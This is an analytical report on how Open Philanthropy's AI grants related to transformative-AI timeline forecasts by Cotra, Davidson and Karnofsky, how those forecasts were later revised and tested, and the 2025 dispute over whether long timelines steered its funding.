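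The writeups of the committee's MIRI grants reveal little of the reasoning behind them. In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, staff wrote that they saw the "basic pros and cons" much as they had in past writeups, but that the committee's aggregated judgments had determined the grant amount. They gave the same explanation for the grants to MIRI in 2020 and to Ought in January 2020. Ought was a research organisation whose work they considered relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend.

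The amounts changed much more than the wording. The 2019 grant came to about $1.3 million a year over two years, and the 2020 grant came to about $3.9 million a year. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant its largest to date. It calculated that, with the rest of the 2019 money, Open Philanthropy would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and Good Ventures supplied the rest.

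Delo's contribution accounts for part of the increase. The committee may also have had a larger budget to divide, or its members may have come to think better of MIRI's research. The earlier writeups do not help much in choosing between these explanations. In 2017 Open Philanthropy referred readers back to its "strong reservations" of 2016, when the advisors doubted that MIRI's research would be useful if AI came early through deep learning. If staff did see the pros and cons similarly in 2020, that doubt was still among the cons, and the committee gave MIRI far more money despite it.

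### The case for AI governance grants

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a December 2020 post, gives the fullest public rationale from these years. AI governance here means the laws, policies, institutions and norms that affect how AI turns out for society, including those inside companies. The post opens with the Nunn–Lugar Act, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons after a report funded by two foundations impressed several senators. Staff used the example only to show how much technology governance can achieve.

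The time horizon is in the introduction, where staff wrote of advanced AI capabilities that "will be fielded in the coming decades". They gave no probability for this, although Cotra had released her draft three months earlier. The notes cite Cotra only for a definition: software with at least as profound an effect on the world's trajectory as the industrial revolution. To explain their focus on transformative AI, staff referred readers to Karnofsky's 2016 post on the philanthropic opportunity, which used the 10% estimate.

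Cotra's median was for AI that speeds up economic growth, so it would not have fitted this definition very well. The governance post also covers harm, and its example is a few limited AI systems that automate parts of nuclear command and become the main cause of an accidental nuclear war. Staff hoped that this was very unlikely, but it would need neither general intelligence nor an enormous training run, so a forecast of when people could afford to train a transformative model does not cover it.

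#### From sign uncertainty to four kinds of grant

Staff wanted governance grants to improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI, particularly by reducing the risk of catastrophe. Their motive was longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future matter a great deal. They had difficulty finding nearer-term goals that would clearly help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk or let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or leave less time to develop and test safeguards.

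Staff called this "sign uncertainty", because they did not know whether achieving such a goal would be good or bad. In their example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. If there is also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but each expected unit of good now costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. That increase often puts a grant below the benefit per dollar that Open Philanthropy requires.

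This criterion led them to four kinds of work:

- research into how AI may develop and which goals would help, for example at GovAI
- research and advocacy for goals they already thought good, such as better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems are reliable
- field-building, through scholarships, career advice and support for institutions
- training and advice for governments and companies, for example from CSET

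The research might show whether a goal is worth pursuing, and field-building would supply people able to pursue it. Staff were also willing to fund work on immediate policy problems by people with no interest in transformative AI, if persuaded that the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome.

#### Would a date have changed the strategy?

A funder who does research before acting is betting that there will be time to use the results. Extending the staff's example shows how much that bet depends on a timeline. Suppose research can reveal whether the $1 million grant would do harm, so the funder can avoid the bad case and the expected value returns to 40 units. If transformative AI arrives before the research is finished, the funder gets nothing. If the probability of that is *p*, waiting is worth 40 × (1 − *p*) units, compared with 20 for acting immediately, so waiting is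 better as long as *p* is below 50%.

If the research takes until 2036, waiting is worth 36 units at Karnofsky's minimum of 10% and 28 units at a 30% chance of arrival by then. Waiting is the better choice in both cases. If the research has only an even chance of settling the question, and the funder acts anyway when it fails, waiting is better only when *p* is below one third. So staff could defend this strategy without saying whether early arrival had a 10% or a 30% chance, but they would have needed a different strategy if they had thought early arrival more likely than not.

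Staff wrote that annual spending on governance fluctuated greatly, depending on how much staff time was available and "especially" on which opportunities turned up. Their list of 37 grants made at least partly for AI governance fits this description, with seven from 2018, two from 2019 and 17 from 2020. The two from 2019 include the largest grant, to CSET, so the number of grants is a poor measure of spending. The list includes OpenAI, but staff did not repeat their 2017 argument for that grant, which was based on AI's possible early arrival.

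### The 2021 request for proposals

The closest connection between the estimates and a funding decision is in a draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. In autumn 2021 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for money to study alignment in deep learning systems. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the draft's section on risks and warned that it might not represent the organisation's views as a whole. They thought it plausible that "later this century" AI systems would do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people, and supported this with a footnote citing Cotra's report, both of Davidson's reports and Karnofsky's series.

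The published timeline estimates showed that the possibility of transformative AI deserved attention, but the differences between them did not affect the argument in the grant writeups. Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 would be enough to make the writeups' claim plausible, and so would Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of transformative AI. Moving Cotra's median from 2050 to 2080 would give no reason to change the claim.

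Timing may have mattered more to the choice of research. Open Philanthropy limited the request to scenarios in which people build advanced AI from large neural networks. That assumption is safer if advanced AI arrives in fifteen years than if it arrives in seventy, when researchers may be using something else. Applicants could propose ways to measure dangerous behaviour, improve human feedback, understand how networks work internally or make models honest. Several of these projects could use existing language models. Staff were especially interested in risks that might appear suddenly across the world with "limited time to react". They did not say how soon they expected any of this to matter.

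Two people connected with the estimates helped write the detailed descriptions of the research. Cotra co-wrote the one on human feedback, and Jacob Steinhardt, an advisor on the 2016 estimate, co-wrote the one on measuring and forecasting risks, according to *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021). Their views about timing could have influenced the request for proposals without being cited in it. The request led to $16.6 million in awards, which Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates to April 2022.

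### What a missing date can show

How much an omission reveals depends on how likely staff were to mention a timeline if they had used one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader starts out thinking it 50% likely that a timeline affected a grant. If staff writing a one-paragraph page would mention a timeline 5% of the time when it had affected the decision and 1% of the time when it had not, finding no mention lowers the reader's probability only to 49%. For a long argument such as the one for CSET, the chances might be 50% and 5%, and finding no mention would lower the reader's probability to 34%. Even many short pages without a timeline would be weak evidence, since staff wrote them to the same pattern.

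Timelines may have influenced a grant even if its writeup omits them, as Daniel Dewey's grants suggest. He investigated nine of the 21, including all four classes of the AI Fellowship, one of them with a colleague. None of the nine writeups includes the twenty-year criterion or the probability for 2036 from his 2017 talk. He may have stopped using the criterion, but it is at least as likely that he still used it and nobody included it in the writeups. He had thought that funding PhD students was the kind of grant that would meet it.

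A timeline could also have influenced grants before anyone considered a particular grantee. Karnofsky's estimate had helped to make AI a priority in 2016, and every later AI grant depended on that choice. A shorter timeline could have increased the money the committee had to divide and the number of staff looking for opportunities in AI governance, without changing the writeup of a grant to MIRI or CSET. The internal writeups would be much better evidence about individual grants, because programme officers wrote them to persuade the people who approved the money.

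## 2022 to 2026: how the estimates were revised and tested

In August 2022, two years after releasing her draft, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036, the end of the twenty-year window, rose from about 15% to about 35%. Other forecasters later compared her assumptions with measurements from after 2020 and found that she had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which made her dates too late.

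### Cotra's new estimates

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% (model output) | 15% |
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median year | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra called the new numbers volatile, and they are close to what she had considered aggressive two years before. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the aggressive version of her 2020 model had a median of 2040 and gave a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036, while the conservative version had a median of 2090 and gave a 2% chance by 2036.

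The main reason she shifted her median by ten years was that she now thought less capable AI would suffice. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work of machine learning research and engineering. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, first building AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would cut the remaining time to one year.

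The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had originally argued for long horizons because she had seen little evidence that models could learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but she had come to doubt that the first transformative models would need that ability. AI developers could train models on huge amounts of existing code, which records most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation. She also gave separate weight to a scaled-up language model with a horizon of about one second. Her short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds, and in her formula the compute requirement is proportional to the horizon.

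Cotra concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. In the worked example for the medium-horizon anchor, this correction alone moves the date from about 2044 to about 2040. She also noted that deep learning had kept improving with scale, and that progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters expected.

DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla, by contrast, pointed toward longer timelines, because it suggested that a model of a given size needs more training data than Cotra had thought. A reader found it odd that a better training method would lengthen timelines. It does in Cotra's framework because she estimates the model's size from the brain, so more data per parameter means the training run needs more compute. Someone who started from a target level of performance would instead conclude that timelines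 should be shorter.

#### Objections to the revision

Another reader questioned whether automating AI researchers would speed up the field as much as Cotra supposed, since the automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for compute. On two of the benchmarks that had surprised forecasters, the record results came from fairly simple techniques and an enormous amount of computation.

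Others objected that Cotra gave transformative AI a nearly 4% chance a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for long without producing transformative AI. When that growth slowed, she said, the yearly chance would stop rising so fast. A reader answered that she would have to be very sure the slowdown would come around 2040 to justify such a sharp drop.

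Cotra was unsure how much the revision mattered for decisions. In theory it was a reason to move money from other areas, such as biological risks, to AI. But she wrote that the organisation had already wanted to spend more on AI and was limited mainly by its capacity to find and evaluate grants. She expected the change mostly to make her stress urgency more when recruiting.

### Davidson's takeoff model

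Cotra had projected that trends in spending, hardware and algorithms would continue regardless of what AI could do. In early 2023 Open Philanthropy published a model by Davidson in which AI speeds up the work of improving AI. He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020, so the starting point was AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

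Davidson guessed that the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how fast effective compute would grow.

- In a simple calculation with only human investment, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so the transition takes eight years.
- A more careful treatment of investment, with more of its bottlenecks, raises this to about twelve years.
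- Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy reduces it to about five.
- Running the model many times with different assumptions gives a median of about three, partly because research on software and hardware may be easier to automate than other work.

The last calculation gave a 10% chance that the transition would take less than ten months and a 10% chance that it would take more than twelve years.

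The model's median date for AGI was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gave for Cotra's framework using the same distribution of compute requirements. His date was earlier because he allowed more spending on the largest training run, included the gains from automation, and considered that people might use huge amounts of compute to run less capable systems.

The 2023 model's result is consistent with the 8% chance of AGI by 2036 that Davidson published in 2021, because the 2021 estimate mostly left out evidence about compute requirements, which the 2023 model depends on. The model assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. It does not account for data shortages or the delay between developing an AI system and using it.

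### Measuring the inputs

The feedback that Davidson added, in which AI speeds up its own development, explains little of why Cotra's dates now look late. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 that this speedup had barely begun. He looked for the error in Cotra's inputs instead, using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which compared the model's assumptions with data from Epoch AI.

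By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would become cheaper. They left out the growing length of training runs, which also added compute. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured improvement was about 200%. The compute needed for a given result halves every two years and eight months at 30% a year, but in under eight months at 200%.

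Cotra based her rate mainly on the study of systems matching AlexNet's performance at image recognition. Alexander argued that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2020, and that researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Later research suggested that measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one. Cotra had also adjusted the historical rate downward, which added to the error.

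Effective compute combines these inputs. Alexander gave its growth as 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. Crox's comparison with Davidson's original model shows a larger difference, about 12-fold against 2.5-fold. GPT-3's training run in 2020 used about eleven orders of magnitude less compute than the median requirement for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Closing that gap takes 11 / log₁₀(*g*) years if effective compute grows *g*-fold a year.

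| | Expected growth per year | Years to close the gap | Measured growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6-fold | 20 | 10.7-fold | 11 |
| Crox | About 2.5-fold | 28 | About 12-fold | 10 |

Alexander attributed most of the error to algorithms, but in Crox's comparison hardware and spending account for about half of the difference. Crox found physical compute growing four- to five-fold a year, against roughly 1.9-fold in Davidson's original settings. Both comparisons imply that the gap would close around 2030 if growth continued at the measured rate.

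Growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2020 would close the gap by 2040, ten years before Cotra's median. Her median was later because she expected growth to slow as spending approached a share of GDP and algorithms approached a limit.

That limit complicates Alexander's claim that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. At 200% a year, algorithmic progress would reach the medium-horizon anchor's thousandfold limit in 2026, and the worked example would still give 2044. Removing the limit as well moves the date to about 2032. Anyone who updates her model therefore has to decide how long rapid algorithmic progress can last, and a few years of measurements are not enough to determine this.

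#### Crox's date of 2030

Alexander wrote that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Epoch's numbers replace the old ones. Crox made two changes to reach that date, only one of which concerned growth.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch's growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

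Crox lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. He assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the work of AI research, then used Davidson's estimates to calculate how much more compute full automation would take. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030. Using Epoch's measurements without the guess about automation gives a date of late 2034, four years later than the date Alexander reported.

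Crox also thought training compute could grow at its current pace only until about 2030, when a company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Some critics believe Epoch's method overstates algorithmic progress, because an improvement that makes existing models cheaper may not help much with larger ones. Either problem would make the eleven-year calculation too optimistic.

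#### Other forecasts of the same inputs

Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, were much further off than Cotra on training costs. In 2022 they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra had expected a $1 billion run by 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. Cotra's figure was about two and a half times that amount. The superforecasters' figure was less than a tenth of it, though their forecast was for a slightly earlier date.

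*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* applies these lower expectations to Cotra's model. With the superforecasters' median inputs and her own compute requirements, the median date for transformative AI moves to about 2090.

Models built on other principles also tended to give late dates. Epoch AI combined Cotra's and Davidson's estimates with three others, giving Cotra's half the weight, and got a median of 2089. Her model had the earliest median of the five.

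Cotra's central forecast was still too confident about some inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she had used single values for the halving times of hardware prices and compute requirements. Using a range for each would have put more probability on very early and very late dates, and might have shown readers sooner how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

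### The compute requirement

The measurements show how fast effective compute has grown, but they give no direct evidence of how much a transformative model needs. Data from 2020 to 2025 would look the same whether the requirement were 10^30 or 10^40 FLOP. Changing the assumed gap between GPT-3 and a transformative model by four orders of magnitude in either direction shows how much this uncertainty matters.

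| Size of the gap | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 orders of magnitude | 13 years | 7 years |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 20 years | 11 years |
| 15 orders of magnitude | 27 years | 15 years |

When growth is faster, uncertainty about the requirement has less effect on the date. Eight orders of magnitude take about 14 years at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. This helps explain why people with very different views about the brain can now have similar timelines, if they expect rapid growth to continue.

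Alexander tried to narrow the requirement with data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. Systems that were not AGI had easily completed tasks that take people a few seconds, so he ruled out Cotra's shortest horizons. He also thought horizons of years were unlikely, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones.

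However, METR's measure differs from Cotra's horizon length, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change during training helped. A model might learn from many short examples and then complete a task lasting hours, as she had suggested in 2020. If so, METR's results could even be evidence that training on short horizons is enough for long tasks. The results do not rule out her short-horizon anchor, because a larger model trained in the same way might still be transformative.

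Alexander added that the choice of anchor mattered less than critics had expected. The highest and lowest requirements roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He was unsure whether this was due to good design or luck. He also noted that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026. Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress had therefore held up, although Yudkowsky had been right that her dates were probably too late.

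### Current forecasts

In the same post, Alexander wrote that Cotra's original date "no longer seems plausible" for AGI, and that most current estimates fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Many of the earliest dates are for a narrower achievement than the one she forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI able to raise world growth about tenfold | Median 2050 |
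| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, perhaps through automated AI research | Median 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Median 2043 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median 2029 |
| Lifland, 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median in the early 2030s |
| Cotra, later comment | A milestone considerably weaker than her 2020 definition | Median 2031 or 2032 |

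Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario for how AI might soon transform the world. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence about one year after coding is automated, and Lifland expects it after about two. In mid-2026, their group moved its dates slightly earlier. Cotra had similarly argued in 2022 that AI able to do AI research would quickly lead to AI able to do everything else. A reader who doubts that step could accept Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates for automated coding and still expect transformative AI decades later.

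AI researchers have given later dates in surveys. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a 40% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 and a median date of 2059, according to Epoch AI's summary. The 40% is close to the 36% by 2050 that Karnofsky's 2021 estimates imply, but the survey answers are now four years old.

Cotra has shortened her timelines further since her 2022 update. In a later comment she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 for a milestone considerably weaker than her 2020 definition. Her original model gave about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said there was a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from that of the hunter-gatherer era. That would be a larger change than the industrial revolution, but the remark does not include a median date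 for a tenfold rise in growth.

#### Is 2050 still reasonable for the growth definition?

Some defenders of the 2020 estimate argue that a median near 2050 remains reasonable for what Cotra was forecasting. Economic growth of 30% a year is much harder to reach than automated coding, or even AI that can do most office work. An economy also needs factories, power stations and machines that can act in the physical world, and people may be slow to let AI make important decisions. One forecaster who used a threshold of 30% growth, or an event of comparable significance, had a median of 2047 at the end of 2022, although he thought the most likely period was around 2035.

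AI could take a long time to spread through the economy after it is invented. *My AI Opinions*, also on Alexander's blog, gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. If AI that can do almost all cognitive work arrives in 2035 and takes ten or fifteen years to spread, explosive growth would begin between 2045 and 2050.

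Slow adoption does not fully support a 2050 median on Cotra's definition. She counted software as transformative if it *would* raise growth tenfold when used everywhere it was profitable, so AI that people were slow to adopt could qualify before growth changed. The stronger argument for a median near 2050 is that even widely used AI might not produce such growth without years of investment in robots and factories. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, before Epoch's later measurements.

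### Halfway to 2036

The twenty-year window that Karnofsky set in May 2016 is now just past its midpoint, and transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, has not arrived. This is little evidence about whether he was right to give it at least a 10% chance by 2036, since a probability of exactly 10% would still mean a 90% chance that it doesn't arrive by then.

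Even the end of the window will be an uneven test. If no transformative AI exists by 2036, the result will favour a 1% estimate over a 10% estimate by a factor of only 1.1, because the two estimates imply probabilities of 99% and 90% for that outcome. If transformative AI does arrive by then, the result will favour the 10% estimate by a factor of 10. Neither outcome could refute "at least 10%", which is compatible with every probability from 10% upwards.

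As years pass without transformative AI, the older estimates imply a lower probability for the rest of the window. Karnofsky's minimum of 10% over twenty years leaves about 5% for the last ten if the yearly chance is constant. Davidson calculated in 2021 that his 8% should fall to 4.6% if AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025. Cotra's 2022 numbers included a 10% chance by 2026, so if this year ends without transformative AI, they leave about 28% for the period to 2036. These calculations leave out what else people have learned about AI since the forecasts, which most of the forecasters discussed here have treated as a reason to raise the probability.

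Some of the claims behind the estimates are easier to check. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that learning from unlabelled data might be hard enough to slow AI progress dramatically, but by 2020 GPT-3 had learned most of what it could do from unlabelled text. His impression that the remaining problems might share solutions has held up fairly well, since one general method has continued to improve performance on many kinds of task. Cotra's estimate of the cost of large training runs was close, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. There is still no comparable test of her estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires, or of the 65% probability that Carlsmith gave for 2070.

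## The dispute over whether long timelines steered the money

Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of holding bad beliefs about AI and letting them control its funding in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked people with inside knowledge to refute the charge, and several tried, including Karnofsky. Their replies are unusually direct testimony about how the estimates affected funding, though most of it is from memory and some is from people with a stake in the answer.

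### The charge

Yudkowsky objected to the beliefs that the median date for AGI was thirty years away or more and that the chance of "utter AI ruin" was 10% or less. He thought Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, especially its Oxford branch, had reached both beliefs by invalid reasoning, then let them control funding and promoted them publicly at the expense of saner ones.

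Yudkowsky's evidence on timelines was Cotra's 2020 report, whose median estimate for transformative AI was thirty years away. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI even later. He also cited Carlsmith's 2021 report, which put the risk of ruin at about 5%. He thought Carlsmith had committed the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a misleadingly small number.

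He also wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on this sort of worldview. He said they advised MIRI to address its case to those premises. He did not name the staff or give a date, and Karnofsky's long reply did not address the conversation.

Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if someone showed that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of ruin had decided where substantial money went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count tolerance of internal disagreement, forum posts by mid-level employees, or statements conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He thought such statements had done harm, and compared them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that there is a 10% chance it will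 go down as early as next week.

He accepted only evidence from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the Effective Altruism Forum page for *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he explained that ChatGPT had changed which opinions earned people contemptuous looks. He theorized that staff had adopted whatever views would get an acceptable mix of looks from the people they cared about. If so, a shorter timeline announced in 2023 would reveal little about what they had believed in 2020.

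The charge that long timelines steered the money combines claims about what people believed, what Open Philanthropy publicised and what it funded. Each could be true without the others. A funder might expect transformative AI in 2060, publish that estimate, and still spend most of its money preparing for it to arrive in 2035.

### What people believed

Yudkowsky was largely right about the leadership's timelines. On the LessWrong page for *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky wrote that his November 2021 blog post was probably the best public account of his views at the time and for several years before. In that post he gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, ten years after Cotra's median. This fits Yudkowsky's memory that the leadership expected AI later than she did. Karnofsky now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031.

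A researcher who had worked at CHAI while Open Philanthropy funded it, and who had some knowledge of its views beyond the public documents, largely agreed. The researcher wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation in about 2020, they would be a median timeline of roughly thirty years and a roughly 10% chance of ruin, though this left out "tons of detail". In the OpenAI writeup, staff called arrival within twenty years "sooner than expected", which is evidence of a similar outlook in 2017.

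Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's views on the risk of AI ruin is less accurate. He thought the organisation put the risk at 10% or less. But in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky, who headed its AI work, wrote publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. Yudkowsky objected that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Another commenter thought Karnofsky had meant something catastrophic, and Karnofsky agreed that this had been his view for most of the period.

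Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the strongest testimony that beliefs inside Open Philanthropy varied. He said many staff had median timelines under thirty years and put the risk from AI above 10%. He thought at the time that Carlsmith's low estimate was silly, and he believed most people working on AI risk grants also expected a higher risk. He did not name these people or say how many there were, so his account does not show how much authority they had.

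The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra estimated in her report. He recalled that during what he called the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", a couple of leading machine learning researchers in AI safety began arguing for five-year timelines, and many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AI in ten to twenty years. He thought the researchers' dates had been much too early but found their reasons remarkably insightful, especially their emphasis on making models larger.

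Some evidence from the time supports his memory. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* reported that, between 2016 and 2018, a vague guess of 25 to 100 years had given way to a view that AGI was quite possible within twenty years and quite likely within thirty. This is only one person's account, but it was not reconstructed years later.

#### The 2017 exercise at Oxford

In 2017, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, though not Nick Bostrom, to draw curves showing their probability that AGI would exist by each year. They did not see one another's curves. Ord reported medians of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079 for the eight curves.

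The median of the eight answers is 2034, seventeen years after the exercise, and removing any one person's answer would not change it. Only two of the eight people expected to wait more than thirty years, but their answers raise the mean to about 2041. Ord concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford.

He was right about the timelines of this group. Yudkowsky's description is a better fit for what Ord, the group's most prominent author, wrote about ruin, since Ord's book put the existential risk from AI at 10%. When someone asked Yudkowsky whom he meant by the Oxford branch, he named MacAskill as an example. MacAskill admitted that he had been wrong about timelines but did not think his views represented everyone else's.

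The exercise provides little evidence about Open Philanthropy itself, because the institute received its money but did not decide its grants, and Open Philanthropy staff may never have seen the curves. However, Ord's figures show that three years before Cotra's draft, a median of less than twenty years was a normal opinion among researchers Open Philanthropy funded.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Median | Years ahead |
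|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | AGI | 2034 (middle answer) | 17 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 | 30 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 | 39 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | 18 |

Some commenters did not accept that the later dates were mistakes. One, titotal, pointed out that nobody could yet call them bad, since neither AGI nor ruin had happened. Matthew Barnett thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for Cotra's demanding definition. But Yudkowsky's question about who controlled the money does not depend on who was right about the date.

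### What Open Philanthropy publicised

Before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy's staff published estimates that were more cautious than the range of private opinion described in the replies. One person recalled a confidential 2018 talk by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it regarded as senior advisers on AI. According to this person, the speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this secret, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. This person thought such secrecy significantly affected what Open Philanthropy appeared to believe.

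The witness named nobody, and the talk had taken place seven years earlier. If the account is accurate, influential people near the organisation did take short timelines seriously, as its defenders say, but chose not to say so publicly, which is part of Yudkowsky's complaint.

#### The takeoff model

Davidson's takeoff model, which gave a median of 2043 for AGI, came out about two months after ChatGPT. The former CHAI researcher doubted that Open Philanthropy had held it back until short timelines became respectable. The organisation's large reports took more than a year and went through extensive outside review, so it could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, revised its communications strategy and finished a polished report in two months.

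Somebody who did much of the engineering for the model then wrote that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest. According to the engineer, Davidson spent the next year adding features, checking the results and responding to feedback, and had a nearly final report well before ChatGPT was released.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that staff wrote or released the report to suit the new mood. But it does not meet Yudkowsky's test. Outsiders had not seen the spreadsheet, so it did not publicise shorter timelines, and the engineer did not claim that it had changed any grants.

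Cotra's August 2022 update comes closer. It was published before ChatGPT was released, and its median estimate was eighteen years away. But she posted it on a forum as a staff member, and Yudkowsky had ruled out forum posts by staff below the leadership unless the organisation itself endorsed them.

#### Public reasoning or promotion

Several people thought Yudkowsky had mistaken research for advocacy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher in the effective altruism movement, described the reports as "earnest attempts" by staff to work out what was true and let others argue with it. He thought Yudkowsky overstated the beliefs but was right about their direction. He wrote that it was slightly confusing that the reports came from a big funder's staff, but that this mattered much less to him than having someone discuss the question in such detail.

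Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but complained that they did not realise how hard it is to form beliefs without being influenced by what pleases one's funders and friends. He wrote that he would probably not have objected to Cotra's report if Open Philanthropy had labelled it as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

Cotra's disclaimers and her request not to spread the graphs support Cotton-Barratt, at least regarding her report. They are hard to reconcile with a publicity campaign, although a report can become influential without one. The former CHAI researcher did not remember Open Philanthropy trying to promote the estimates, but acknowledged that some communities deferred to them heavily, more because Open Philanthropy's staff had a reputation for good thinking than because it had money.

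Karnofsky, by contrast, wanted his series to persuade people. In his 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that a lot of what held Open Philanthropy back was how few people shared its view of the world, and he hoped a written account would help. He also described the series as part of a larger project that Open Philanthropy had been pursuing for two years, which makes it harder to treat the series as a purely personal project.

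Karnofsky promoted a greater sense of urgency than most of his readers already had. He wrote in 2025 that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had felt like a big bet on fast progress compared with what most people implicitly believed. Yudkowsky instead compared what happened with a world in which Open Philanthropy had said nothing. He suspected that MIRI's warnings might have gained more attention in that world, and thought that in practice only ChatGPT had changed many minds. Neither had much evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

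#### The saner beliefs

Anyone who says that Open Philanthropy promoted its views "at the expense of saner beliefs" has to identify the saner beliefs. Karnofsky could think of very few people who had published forecasts that were as specific and now look more correct. He credited Daniel Kokotajlo as an exception, and described Yudkowsky's own statements as suggesting short timelines but vague and hard to interpret.

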